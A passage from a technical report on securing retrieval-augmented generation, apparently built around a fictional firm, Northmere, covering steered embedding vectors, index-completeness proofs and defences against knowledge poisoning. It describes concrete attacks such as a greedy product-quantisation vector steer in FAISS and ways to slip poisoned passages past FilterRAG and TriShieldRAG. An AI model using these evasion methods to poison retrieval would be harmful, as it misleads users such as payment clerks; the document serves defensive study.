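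Near-duplicates could do more damage at Northmere. Last year's supplier policy and this year's might differ only in a telephone number. The margin by which one passage outranks another cannot exceed the angle between their vectors, and the average similarity that Patil found between passages differing in one number corresponds to an angle of about 3 or 4 degrees, depending on the embedding model. With a threshold of 0.99, an attacker could put last year's version of a typical pair first for any question about it. This would work only if the store contained both versions, which is another reason to keep only the current one in the search index. If someone changed one digit in a contract, the old vector would probably also pass the same threshold, whereas a hash would detect the edit.

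### Compressed stores

Compression requires a larger tolerance, and in some formats the storage error alone is larger than almost any margin. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set each format's tolerance at the largest error among untampered vectors in their data, so that the audit would raise no false alarms, and then applied the margin law.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Exposed queries |
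|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| Scalar quantisation, 8 bits | 0.35–0.56° | 2–14.5% |
| Scalar quantisation, 4 bits | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary quantisation | 41–47° | 100% |

The ranges cover five collections and two embedding models. Wanger's results for product quantisation correspond to errors of similar size, about 28 and 41 degrees. A stricter audit would lower the exposure but reject some legitimate entries.

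The figures in the table are calculations from margins. To test an actual attack, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built an index in the FAISS library from 57,638 documents of FiQA, the finance collection. The index used product quantisation, with one codebook entry for every eight numbers of a vector. For each of 60 target queries, the attack went as follows:

1. The program chose a wrong document that originally ranked between 11th and 60th.
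2. It replaced the document's codes with the codebook entries that most raised its score for the query.
3. It undid the least useful replacements until the altered vector passed the audit.

All 60 altered vectors passed the check. The chosen document ranked first for 25% of the targets (95% confidence interval 16 to 37%). The margin law gave an exposure of 100% for this index, but it assumes that the attacker starts with the closest rival and can choose any vector. In the experiment, the attacker started with a lower-ranked document and had to build its vector from codebook entries. The attack also used a greedy search for codes, so a better search might succeed more often.

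The attack's success shows that a tolerance wide enough for product quantisation can accept vectors that an attacker chose for a particular question. The attack did not exploit a flaw in FAISS, which stores and searches vectors but does not audit their integrity.

### A steered note on a Raspberry Pi

To measure the effect on answers, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a Raspberry Pi 5. They used 100 questions that the collection could answer and added one chunk, an editorial note stating that the requested information was not available. The note's text stayed the same, but for each question they gave it a vector intended to place it among the three passages in the prompt, within whatever tolerance the verifier allowed.

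| Condition | Note reached the prompt | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, threshold 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, threshold 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

With the looser threshold, the attack nearly halved the share of correct answers. Almost all the lost answers became refusals, and wrong answers stayed at about one in nine. The experiment therefore shows that a steered note can suppress information, but not that a language model would give a clerk false payment instructions.

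The threshold of 0.999 worked well here because the note was on a different subject from the questions, and a turn of 2.56 degrees was too small to bring it into the prompt. Northmere's address passage is already close to questions about changed bank accounts. For a passage that close, the 17 to 25% from the margin law is a better guide than the 2% in this test.

The experiment also assumes that a reviewer approved the note, even though it contains an instruction that affects the model's answer. A reviewer might well notice such a note among supplier policies. The address passage would be harder to object to because its text is genuine.

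### Discarding the supplied vectors

A verifier that has recomputed the embeddings can build the index from them and discard the vectors that came with the text. The publisher then has no influence through the vectors, and differences between the publisher's hardware and the verifier's no longer matter. Northmere already has the embedding program this requires, because it uses one to turn questions into vectors.

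Most of the computation goes into embedding each chunk once. With MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi could process its 950-passage collection in about a minute, while the larger BGE-M3 took 29 minutes. On an Apple M2 laptop's graphics processor, MiniLM took 106 seconds for the 57,638 finance documents, and BGE-M3 took 462 seconds for 5,000 of them. At BGE-M3's rate, a million similar documents would take about 26 hours, which is practical for a single rebuild but too long to repeat every night.

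Checking vectors on a small device also slows the language model. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight text-vector pairs per second slowed the model's output by 23 to 31%. Re-embedding at full speed slowed it by about 65 to 74%, so it is better to do this while the model is idle.

Discarding the supplied vectors repairs the address passage but does not reveal that someone had steered it, so a dishonest employee could keep submitting altered vectors unnoticed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore recommend comparing the stored entry with the recomputed one before replacing it. If the two differ, the operator can record the discrepancy, reject the batch and investigate who signed it.

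### Requiring identical bits

A verifier can require a vector to equal the recomputed one bit for bit, with no tolerance. An attacker then cannot shift the vector's direction even slightly without failing the check, but the publisher and the verifier must get identical results from the same text.

None of the floating-point or eight-bit pipelines that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested fully met this requirement. The machine-learning library PyTorch gave slightly different results when the batch size changed. ONNX Runtime, which runs trained models, was stable across batch sizes on one x86 machine in 32-bit arithmetic but gave different results on ARM. In eight-bit arithmetic, its results also depended on which other texts were in the batch, and individual numbers changed by up to 0.03.

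Suzuki shows that embeddings can match byte for byte in a more controlled system, where the type of graphics processor, the software and the order of additions are fixed. Eleven days later, a second machine with an Nvidia H100 processor also reproduced the first H100's results exactly. No one outside the author's company has reproduced Suzuki's pipeline.

If Northmere adopted exact comparison on such a system, changing the type of graphics processor would make every untampered entry fail the check. Northmere would then have to re-embed the whole collection and record the new configuration. A company that uses a hosted embedding model has less control, because the provider chooses the hardware and the batches and can change either without notice.

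Exact comparison could be easier if different processors added numbers in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, software that makes the order depend only on the size and shape of the calculation and fixes the choices that vendors' libraries normally make for each device. The paper deals with language models, so embedding models would need their own tests. Another approach is to run the model entirely in integer arithmetic, where the order of additions does not matter as long as the totals fit the number format.

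### Comparing codes

When a store compresses its vectors, a verifier can tolerate rounding noise without accepting a wide range of vectors. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose that the verifier recompute the vector, compress it, and compare the resulting codes with the stored ones. Compression removes most rounding noise, because a tiny change in a number usually leaves its code the same.

The exceptions are numbers that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two codes. The verifier handles them with a guard band, a narrow zone on either side of each boundary. The procedure is:

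1. Compute the embedding from the stored text and compress it with a trusted codebook.
2. Mark an entry as ambiguous if the verifier's own value lies inside a guard band.
3. Accept the stored vector only if every code equals the verifier's, or is the neighbouring code at an ambiguous entry.
4. Replace the accepted codes with the verifier's own.

Suppose a scalar code can take the values 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the boundary between the first two is 0.105. The verifier computes 0.1050001 and rounds it to 0.11. The publisher's processor computed 0.1049999 and rounded it to 0.10. With a guard band of 0.0000003, the verifier marks the entry as ambiguous and accepts 0.10, but then stores 0.11. It would reject a stored 0.12. If it had computed 0.107, it would also reject 0.10, because rounding noise could not cause so large a difference.

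For product quantisation, an entry is ambiguous when two codebook entries are almost equally close to that piece of the vector. For binary codes, it is ambiguous when the number being encoded is almost zero. In all formats, the verifier must use its own values to decide which entries are ambiguous. If it used the publisher's values, an attacker could place numbers near the boundaries to make more entries count as ambiguous, and so gain more freedom to change them.

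Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested the method across a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and a Raspberry Pi. Without a guard band, 91 to 99.4% of honest vectors had matching eight-bit scalar codes, compared with at least 99.99% for product quantisation. Product quantisation's coarse codes make it perform badly when vectors are checked against a tolerance, but they help when the codes themselves are compared, because rounding noise seldom moves a piece of a vector across a boundary between codes.

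The verifier needed a guard band of 0.000003 to accept every unaltered vector in the samples when checking eight-bit scalar codes from BGE-M3, and a tenth of that for MiniLM. The method also detected all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack.

An attacker could still choose between two acceptable codes at each ambiguous entry. On SQuAD, this choice let an attacker hijack at most 0.16% of queries with BGE-M3 and none with MiniLM. Replacing the accepted codes with ones the verifier computed removes the choice.

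The verifier has to get the codebook from a source other than the party under audit, because an attacker who supplied it could change what a code stands for and the codes would still match. The verifier also needs the exact model version, the method of splitting text into tokens, the maximum text length and the way the model combines token values into one vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend putting hashes of the codebook and these settings in the signed manifest.

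No independent group appears to have repeated the study, and its authors' company sells software in this field. The code, the data and a log of deviations and exploratory analyses are public, but the log omits experiments that the paper does not report. The margin law follows from geometry, so it does not depend on the study's data. The exposure figures and guard bands come from two embedding models and English collections of at most 57,638 documents, so an operator with a different model or a multilingual collection should measure them again.

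### The five cases

The table assumes the verifier embeds Northmere's texts on a machine the attacker does not control. If the attacker has taken over the embedding program and the verifier uses the same program, the verifier will produce the same steered vector as the one in the store.

| Case | Comparison with a tolerance | Exact or code-level comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | Passes | Passes |
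| 2. Edited passage | Passes if the attacker embeds the new text, and may pass with the old vector if only a number changed | Passes if the attacker embeds the new text, otherwise probably fails |
| 3. Steered vector | Passes if the turn is within the tolerance | Fails, whether the change came before or after signing |
| 4. Missing or old passage | Passes | Passes |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | Passes | Passes |

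Recomputing the vector therefore catches the steered vector that a signature misses. Northmere could run this check before it signs an entry, then use the signature to detect later changes. Without a signature or another audit, someone with write access could steer the vector undetected after it passes the check.

The study did not test an attacker who changes both text and vector. Such an attacker could add a sentence about supplier payments to the address passage, which would move the vector computed from it closer to the clerk's question. Turning that vector slightly, within the tolerance, might then be enough to rank the passage first. Exact and code-level comparison would prevent the turn but not the added sentence, and a passage written to resemble the question may rank first without any change to its computed vector.

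The FAISS experiments also used flat indexes, which compare the query with every stored vector. An index that groups vectors into clusters records a cluster number for each vector, and a verifier can recompute that number like any other code. HNSW is harder to check because the links in its graph can't be derived from the text of a single chunk. Someone who removed the links leading to the telephone rule could prevent the search from reaching it, even though its text and vector still matched.

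## Proving that the index is complete and the search was correct

In Northmere's fourth case, the hosting company removes the telephone rule from the index or restores last year's copy of the store, which lacks the rule. Every entry the agent can still retrieve has a valid signature and a vector that matches its text. To detect either change, Northmere needs a record of everything the store should contain and a way to check that a search used all of it.

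### One hash for a million entries

A single hash of the whole store would reveal any change, but a client that wanted to check one chunk would need every other chunk to recompute it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four chunks with hashes h₁ to h₄:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ | h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ | h₄), root = H(h₁₂ | h₃₄)

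H is the hash function, and | joins two values end to end. To prove that chunk 3 belongs to the tree, the host sends the chunk with h₄ and h₁₂. The client hashes the chunk, computes h₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with the root it already trusts. Each doubling of the store adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one chunk among a million (about 2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

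If Northmere builds the tree itself, signs the root and publishes it, the root becomes a commitment to that snapshot of the store. The host cannot find a different collection with the same root.

### Present, absent and left out

Such a proof shows that a chunk is in the snapshot, but not that the host returned every chunk it should have. If the host leaves out the telephone rule, the agent receives five other chunks, each with a valid proof of 20 hashes. Nobody asks for a proof of the rule, because the clerk doesn't know which chunks should have come back.

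Northmere could ask for its most important chunks by identifier every day. It could also request the hashes of all million entries, which take up about 32 megabytes, and recompute the root from them. Either check shows that the host still has the entries, but not that its searches use them.

Proving that an entry is absent is easy when the entries have a fixed order. If the tree sorts chunks by number, the host can prove that chunk 4711 does not exist by showing that 4710 and 4712 are next to each other. Similarity search has no such fixed order, because the ranking of chunks changes with every question.

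For some kinds of data, a host can rule out whole groups of entries. *Efficient Authentication of Outsourced String Similarity Search* (2016) combines a Merkle tree with a search tree for strings, but leaves changing databases to future work. Similar methods for vectors divide the space into regions and prove that no unsearched region contains a closer vector. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods become impractical with the long vectors that embedding models produce.

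It would also prove more than most stores promise. An approximate search can miss the telephone rule without any dishonesty, so a host that suppresses the rule can blame the algorithm. What a host can prove is that it followed the declared algorithm exactly. For a published commitment com, a query q and a returned list R, the claim is that some snapshot S exists with

Commit(S) = com and Search(S, q) = R

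### Exposing an old copy

Last year's root also has a valid signature. If Northmere published version 41 last night and the host answers from version 12, a client that checks for version 41 will reject the answer, but a client that has been offline for months may not have the current version number.

An append-only log solves most of this problem. Northmere adds each new root to a public list, which has its own Merkle tree. When the list grows, its keeper supplies a few hashes from which a client can compute both the list's old root and its new one. This proves that the new list begins with all the old entries, so nobody can remove version 41 without being detected.

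The keeper could still show different lists to different clients, but clients can detect this by comparing roots. It could also withhold the newest entry. If Northmere publishes a root every night, even when nothing has changed, clients can refuse any root more than a day old.

A server can also protect itself against old data with a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that only goes up. The program that checks it usually runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the server's operator cannot alter. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system that stores a version number v in its database and compares it with the counter c at start-up. The program stops if they differ, for example if an old copy of the database has v = 12 and the server has c = 41. Otherwise, it raises the counter before it accepts any request, so the database stays one step behind until a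 regular shutdown.

A crash also leaves the two numbers unequal, so this system treats it as an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the same difficulty for counters in general, and adds that a counter normally belongs to one server, so moving the program to another server requires help from a trusted party. Counters can also be slow and wear out. According to *CRISP* (2024), these limits made the counters in Intel's SGX enclaves impractical. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* reduces the load by writing a hash of the whole dataset to the counter only periodically.

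*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, where the system stops when it finds an old copy, from rollback resistance, where it recovers enough data to continue. At Northmere, an outage would delay payments, which is better than paying a fraudster.

Northmere may also need to go back to an older version deliberately, for example to restore a clean snapshot after an attack. In the design proposed in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), an authorised rollback creates a new root with a higher counter value, so clients can distinguish it from a replayed copy.

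### Repeating the search on the client

The simplest way to prove that a search was correct is to send the client all the data the search used. In the basic scheme that Zhou and colleagues describe for graph indexes such as HNSW, each leaf of the Merkle tree covers a vector, its identifier and its list of neighbours. The host returns every vector whose distance it measured, with the hashes needed to check them against the signed root. The client then repeats the search, and rejects the answer if the search requires a vector that the host did not send.

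In their example with twelve vectors, the search reads seven, and the host adds only four hashes. Since the tree also covers the neighbour lists, the host cannot hide the telephone rule by removing its links after Northmere has signed the root.

For a collection of 999,000 text embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, one answer took 77.6 megabytes, 93% of which was about 6,000 vectors. Zhou and colleagues' own system, VIDA, avoids sending the vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the dot product and the lengths of the two vectors, so the host sends those numbers with one combined proof that all the dot products are correct.

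On the same embeddings, VIDA was up to 6.6 times as fast as ANNProof, a 2024 system that sends the vectors. Over a simulated 40-megabit mobile connection, getting a verified answer took 0.63 seconds with VIDA and 16.7 seconds with ANNProof. Preparing the authentication data took 5.5 times as long with VIDA on average, and Northmere would have to repeat this step each time it built the index.

The client still learns part of the index, including which entries are neighbours. This would not matter to Northmere, which owns the data, but a company that sells searches of a private patent collection would object.

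### V3DB: a proof on request

*V3DB*, a prototype from March 2026, keeps the index secret by using zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces a client that a calculation on hidden data is correct without revealing the data. The service answers normally and produces a proof only if the client challenges the answer. Its index groups vectors into clusters and compresses them with product quantisation, and a search has five steps:

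1. Measure the distance from the query to the centre of every cluster.
2. Choose the nearest few clusters.
3. For each chosen cluster, calculate a table of distances from the query to the codebook entries, allowing for the cluster's centre.
4. Score every vector in those clusters by adding the table values for its codes.
5. Return the k entries with the lowest scores.

The proof software turns this search into a fixed set of equations that cannot grow when a query reaches a large cluster, so every cluster has the same number of slots. The operator moves surplus vectors to nearby clusters with room and fills the remaining slots with marked blanks. The commitment consists of a Merkle root over the clusters and a hash of the codebooks.

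Sorting inside the equations would be expensive, so the server sorts the scores beforehand and supplies the result. The equations check that the first k scores are in order, that no later score is lower, and that the sorted list has the same contents as the original. For this last check, they compare two products at a random number α:

∏ (α − xᵢ) = ∏ (α − yᵢ)

Here xᵢ are the original values and yᵢ the sorted ones. Suppose the scores are 7, 2 and 5, and the 2 belongs to the telephone rule. With α = 10, the original list gives 3 × 8 × 5 = 120, and so does the correctly sorted list 2, 5, 7. If the server replaces the 2 with a 6, the product is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 and the proof fails. In practice α comes from a very large range, so a false list has almost no chance of giving the right product.

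The host could still return altered text for the right entry if the commitment covered only the entry's identifier. Northmere would have to include the hash of the text in the committed record, or check each chunk's signature as well.

### What the proofs cost

*V3DB* reports proofs up to 22 times as fast as its baseline, which the same researchers built by putting the sorting and table look-ups inside the equations. On an index of 65,536 slots, the baseline needed 527 seconds and 747 gibibytes of memory. The improved version needed 24 seconds and 447 gibibytes, which is far more memory than an ordinary server has. Checking the proof took about 11 milliseconds. On an index of 8,192 slots, the proving time fell from 2.9 seconds to 0.8. At that size, the improved version was slightly slower than the baseline under deliberately minimal settings, where each search covered one cluster and returned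 one result.

The researchers also measured proving times for two collections of a million image descriptors, SIFT1M (128 numbers per vector) and GIST1M (960 numbers). Each search covered 1/128 of the slots, compared with 1/8 in the 65,536-slot test, which helps explain why proving a search of a much larger index could take less time.

| Collection and setting | Proving time | True nearest vector ranked first | True nearest vector in top 100 |
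|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M, cheaper proof | 6.4 s | 45% | 87% |
| SIFT1M, more accurate search | 29 s | 50% | 96% |
| GIST1M, cheaper proof | 13 s | 15% | 42% |
| GIST1M, more accurate search | 264 s | 19% | 52% |

Preparing the index for proofs changed these accuracy figures by less than one percentage point compared with an ordinary index of the same design. The less demanding setting lowered accuracy by about nine to ten points in the last column. Most of the remaining inaccuracy comes from the index design. A client could therefore receive a valid proof for an answer that omits the closest passage.

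The largest collection, 8.8 million text passages from MS MARCO, has accuracy figures but no proving times. Building its index took about an hour in the more accurate setting, so it could be updated nightly. The text embeddings tested had only 384 numbers each, and the proving times for GIST1M suggest that proofs for embeddings with 3,072 numbers would take much longer.

Since proofs are made on request, Northmere could challenge the host by asking for proofs of a random sample of answers. If it challenged 5% of answers, a host that suppressed the telephone rule in 20 of them would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not being challenged on any of the 20. A host that suppressed it only for one large invoice would have a 95% chance. Northmere should therefore ask for a proof whenever an answer could lead to a payment to a new account. If the host refuses, Northmere should stop the payment.

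### Graph indexes and trusted hardware

Proofs for HNSW are harder because the number of steps varies with the query, and the equations must allow for the longest search. *Atlas* stops any search that exceeds a fixed number of steps. When the limit was high enough for 95% of queries to finish, the share of queries whose first result was the true nearest vector fell by less than one percentage point on the collections of integer vectors.

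Atlas proved a search of SIFT1M in 0.8 seconds and a search of 100 million vectors in 2.0 seconds. The client needed 40 milliseconds to check the SIFT1M proof. Proving time depends more on the length of the search than on the size of the collection, because the provider does the size-dependent work once, when it builds the index. On every collection, Atlas found the true nearest vector for more than 90% of queries in at least one practical setting. Atlas and V3DB ran on different machines, but a gap this large in both speed and accuracy favours the graph index. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another proof system for HNSW, needed about 26 seconds per query on SIFT1M, according to Zhou and colleagues.

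Running the whole search in an enclave avoids the overhead of these proofs. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the client checks it. *V3DB* argues that this requires the client to trust the processor's maker and assume that nothing leaks through timing or memory use. It adds that every search has to run in the enclave, even if nobody ever challenges an answer. An enclave that loads its index from an ordinary disk also needs a counter or a log to detect an old copy.

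Neither V3DB nor VIDA reports being used in a working service. A company of Northmere's size may find it simpler to run the index on its own server than to make an untrusted host prove that every search was correct.

### A correct search of a poisoned snapshot

Suppose the pipeline indexes the outsider's false notice overnight, and Northmere signs the new root in the morning. When the clerk asks about Delta Castings, the host can give a correct proof that the notice ranks first. The outcome in each of the five cases depends on whether the attack came before or after Northmere signed the root. The table assumes that the commitment covers the text and that the client knows the current root and demands a proof.

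| Case | Attack before signing | Attack after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | Passes | Fails, because the notice is not in the snapshot |
| 2. Edited passage | Passes | Fails |
| 3. Steered vector | Passes | Fails |
| 4. Missing or old passage | Passes, unless Northmere compares the snapshot with an inventory | Fails |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | Passes | Fails until the next snapshot includes it |

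Who builds and signs the snapshot therefore matters as much as the proof. Zhou and colleagues assume that an honest data owner does both. In V3DB the operator publishes the commitment, so a dishonest operator could leave out the telephone rule before publishing it and still produce a valid proof for every search. An operator could also hide the rule in an HNSW index by cutting the links to it before committing to the index. If the build program always gives the same output for the same input, Northmere can detect either change by rebuilding the index from its own inventory and comparing the roots.

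Comparing codes can catch a steered vector before Northmere signs the snapshot. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest making the same comparison when one site copies its store to another.

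## Screening retrieved text for false or hostile content

The outsider's notice in Northmere's first case and the employee's note in the fifth were false when written, so both can pass every check of signatures, vectors and search results. Northmere has to judge their claims to tell them from honest text.

A program cannot telephone Delta Castings, so it has to rely on signs that often accompany false text. Published defences use four kinds of sign:

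- the wording of a passage, such as how much of it repeats the question;
- resemblance among the retrieved passages, and conflict with what the language model learned in training;
- the model's internal state just before it answers;
- agreement among answers that the model gives from one passage at a time.

Most of these defences run after retrieval, when the program can compare each passage with the question. But this makes every query slower, and a rejected passage usually stays in the store.

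### Words from the question

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Nonsense passages have high perplexity, but the PoisonedRAG texts read smoothly because language models write them. Zou and colleagues tested perplexity as a detector, and *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes their AUC as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. Both are worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the poisoned texts usually had lower perplexity than the genuine ones.

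Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for a sign that the attack itself requires. A text that meets both the retrieval and the generation condition tends to be crowded with words from the question and the false answer. Their program, FilterRAG, measures that crowding:

1. Retrieve more passages than the prompt needs.
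2. Give a small language model the question and one passage, and record its answer.
3. Find every word in the passage that resembles a word in the question or in that answer. Near-synonyms count.
4. Divide the number of times these words occur by the number of different words in the passage.
5. Discard the passage if the result, its density, reaches a threshold, by default 0.2. Pass the best of the remaining passages to the main model.

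Suppose the false notice has 40 different words, and words such as "new", "bank", "account" and "email" occur 14 times in it. Its density is 14/40 = 0.35, so the program discards it. A general page about supplier records with 120 different words and 12 matches scores 0.10 and stays. The telephone rule is short and also mentions new bank accounts, so it might score as high as the false notice.

The tests of FilterRAG used the poisoned texts and 100 questions per collection from PoisonedRAG. With GPT-4, FilterRAG reduced the share of replies containing the attacker's answer from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. Even without poison, string matching found that answer in 9%, 5% and 2% of replies, so most of the remaining matches may not be due to the attack. The share of correct answers was one to four percentage points lower than in an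 unpoisoned system.

With LLaMA-3 as the main model, accuracy fell further. Correct answers on HotpotQA dropped from 67% without an attack to 54% with FilterRAG, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that performance stays within 0.2% of the original system. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. The table gives the figures for MS-MARCO and GPT-4.

| Density threshold | Poison among the passages passed on | Replies with the attacker's answer | Correct replies |
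|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 54% | 28% |

A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a small classifier that also uses perplexity and two related measures. It usually kept more correct answers, but an operator needs labelled examples of poisoned text to train it.

Edemacu and colleagues fixed each retrieved set at two poisoned and two genuine passages, and put two passages in the prompt. A perfect filter therefore always leaves enough genuine text to fill the prompt, but it would not if the whole set were poisoned. An attacker who knows the formula could also dilute the notice by adding 40 different words about invoices and opening hours. This would lower its density from 0.35 to 14/80 = 0.175, just under the threshold, although the longer text would probably rank lower for the clerk's question.

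### Clusters and the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, screens retrieved passages in two stages. The first groups the passages' vectors with K-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a few centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Texts that make the same false claim about the same question tend to form one tight group, which the program can remove. In the second stage, the language model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any contradictions.

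A single false notice has no other false notices to cluster with. Mohanty and colleagues add that clustering relies on vector similarity, which the attacker already manipulates to get the text retrieved. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in detectors that look for isolated vectors. The detectors classified poisoned rules as normal because the rules lay in the middle of the collection.

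Dahal and Xiong tested Llama-3-8B with and without an adapted version of TrustRAG, using one PoisonedRAG text per question. With TrustRAG, the number of responses judged to endorse the attacker's answer fell from 35 to 11 of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. A single text forms no cluster for the first stage to detect, so the second stage probably accounts for much of the drop. The questions concern public facts, many of which were in Llama's training data.

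### Reading the model's activations

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, record the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes the first word of its answer. They collected examples of two kinds: genuine passages followed by a correct answer, and poisoned passages followed by the attacker's answer. They then trained a neural network to turn each set of activations into a point, so that points of the same kind lie close together:

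loss = max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0 )

Here a and p are examples of the same kind, n is an example of the other kind, and d is the distance between two examples' points. The loss is zero when n is farther from a than p is by at least the chosen margin. For a new question, the program finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

On Natural Questions, across five models from GPT2-XL to Llama2-13B, RevPRAG detected 98.2 to 99.4% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6 to 1.9% of the correct ones. Even with error rates this low, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If Northmere's agent answered 10,000 questions and ten of the answers were poisoned, a detector that caught 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 1% of correct ones would find about ten poisoned answers and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

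The program needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a hosted model generally do not provide. It also learns from examples of known attacks, which Tan and colleagues generated with PoisonedRAG and two other methods. They suggest retraining it on new data when new attacks appear. The questions again have public answers, so the activations may partly reflect a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, which would not arise for a question about Delta Castings' bank.

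### Answering from one passage at a time

When retrieved passages share one prompt, a single persuasive passage can affect how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues first described in 2024, prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage, or each small group of passages, alone. A program then combines the answers. In the keyword version, it keeps the words that appear in enough of the answers and has the model write the final answer from them.

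The separation makes it possible to certify that the answer to a particular question will stay acceptable if the attacker controls at most a stated number of the retrieved passages, whatever those passages contain. The guarantee does not depend on detecting the poison, so it also covers attackers who know the defence.

A plain vote shows where the limit comes from. Let a be the number of passages that lead to the correct answer without an attack, and b the number that lead to its strongest rival. An attacker who replaces m passages can take at most m votes from the correct answer and give m to the rival. The correct answer is therefore certain to win if

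a − m > b + m, which is the same as a − b > 2m

Suppose the clerk's question retrieves ten passages. Eight support "telephone the supplier", one supports "email is enough", and one says nothing useful. The telephone rule leads by seven votes, and each replaced passage can narrow that lead by at most two, so the vote tolerates up to three replacements. With one poisoned passage, the telephone rule still wins by seven votes to two at worst. With six, it can lose by two votes to seven, and the clerk gets the attacker's answer. Even if all ten passages had originally supported the telephone rule, replacing six would let the attacker win by six votes to four.

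Northmere's main difficulty is that few passages would support the rule, because a company usually writes down a policy only once. If one chunk contains the telephone rule and the other nine are about different matters, the rule leads by a single vote, and the certificate does not cover even one replaced passage. The guarantee suits questions that many independent sources answer, such as the capital of a country. It also covers only the passages counted in the vote, and an attacker who can upload 20 notices may get more of them into the top ten than the certificate allows.

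Results from Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of the keyword version fit this arithmetic. With one poisoned text per question, judged endorsements of the attacker's answer on Natural Questions fell from 42 to 20 of 100. With five poisoned texts per question and room for five passages in the prompt, the system endorsed the attacker's answer on 57% of the questions the judge could clearly label in Natural Questions and 71% in HotpotQA. TrustRAG did so on 3% and 10% of the same questions. When poisoned texts fill the prompt, a vote can count only those texts, whereas TrustRAG can discard them and fall back on the model's training or decline to answer.

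Stricter separation can help with passages that carry hidden commands. Mohanty and colleagues describe Cordon-MAS, in which one agent extracts claims from the passages and another checks them against each other. The model that writes the answer receives only the checked claims, so instructions in the raw text cannot reach it directly. This takes three or four model calls in sequence. The extracting agent still reads the raw text, and a false claim, such as one about email confirmation, may pass if no other passage contradicts it.

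### Three layers, tested twice

An attacker who faces several checks should have to defeat all of them at once. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG on that reasoning, with three layers they call rings.

The first ring examines each document separately. It adds 0.5 to the document's score if the text contains the exact question, 0.4 if the text is short and contains a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it contains stock phrases such as "verified records". It also measures repetition and, if vectors are available, distance from the centre of the collection. The ring blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. The designers intend this check to run at ingestion, but the program would need a list of expected questions to compare with each document at that stage.

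The second ring gives each retrieved passage a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source value is 1 for approved sources and 0.5 for unknown ones. Consistency measures how many of the passage's words also appear in the other retrieved passages. The program drops any passage that scores below 0.35. In the third ring, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the surviving passages, and at least two must agree. If no two agree, the program removes the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

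The system reduced the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG's original texts from 79% to 1% in the full Natural Questions collection. Mohanty and colleagues then reformatted the texts by removing the copied question and giving each document a plausible title. They did not rewrite the false claims or use the retriever. The first ring's score fell from 0.5 to 0, and all 500 documents tested passed.

On the undefended system, the reformatted texts succeeded on 56% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 79% for the originals. But the defence did not lower the reformatted texts' success rate, which was 62% on the defended system. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it. Almost all of the protection in the first test had come from one rule about copied questions.

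The other two rings failed even though Mohanty and colleagues had made the task easier by labelling every planted text as poisoned, which lowered its source value to 0.1. They acknowledge that no real operator could do this, because the defence is meant to find those texts. At Northmere, the insider's false note about the telephone call comes from an approved source, so it scores at least 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, and the second ring could never drop it.

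### When poison stops being a minority

The second and third rings rely on genuine passages outnumbering poisoned ones. Mohanty and colleagues found that, in two of the three collections, poisoned passages began to get higher consistency scores than genuine ones when they made up much less than half of the retrieved set. They had first assumed that the score would work as long as the poisoned share stayed below half.

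| Collection | Share of poison at which false passages score as more consistent | Most trusted passage is false when four in five are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21% | 32% of questions |
| HotpotQA | 25% | 63% of questions |
| MS-MARCO | 56% | 12% of questions |

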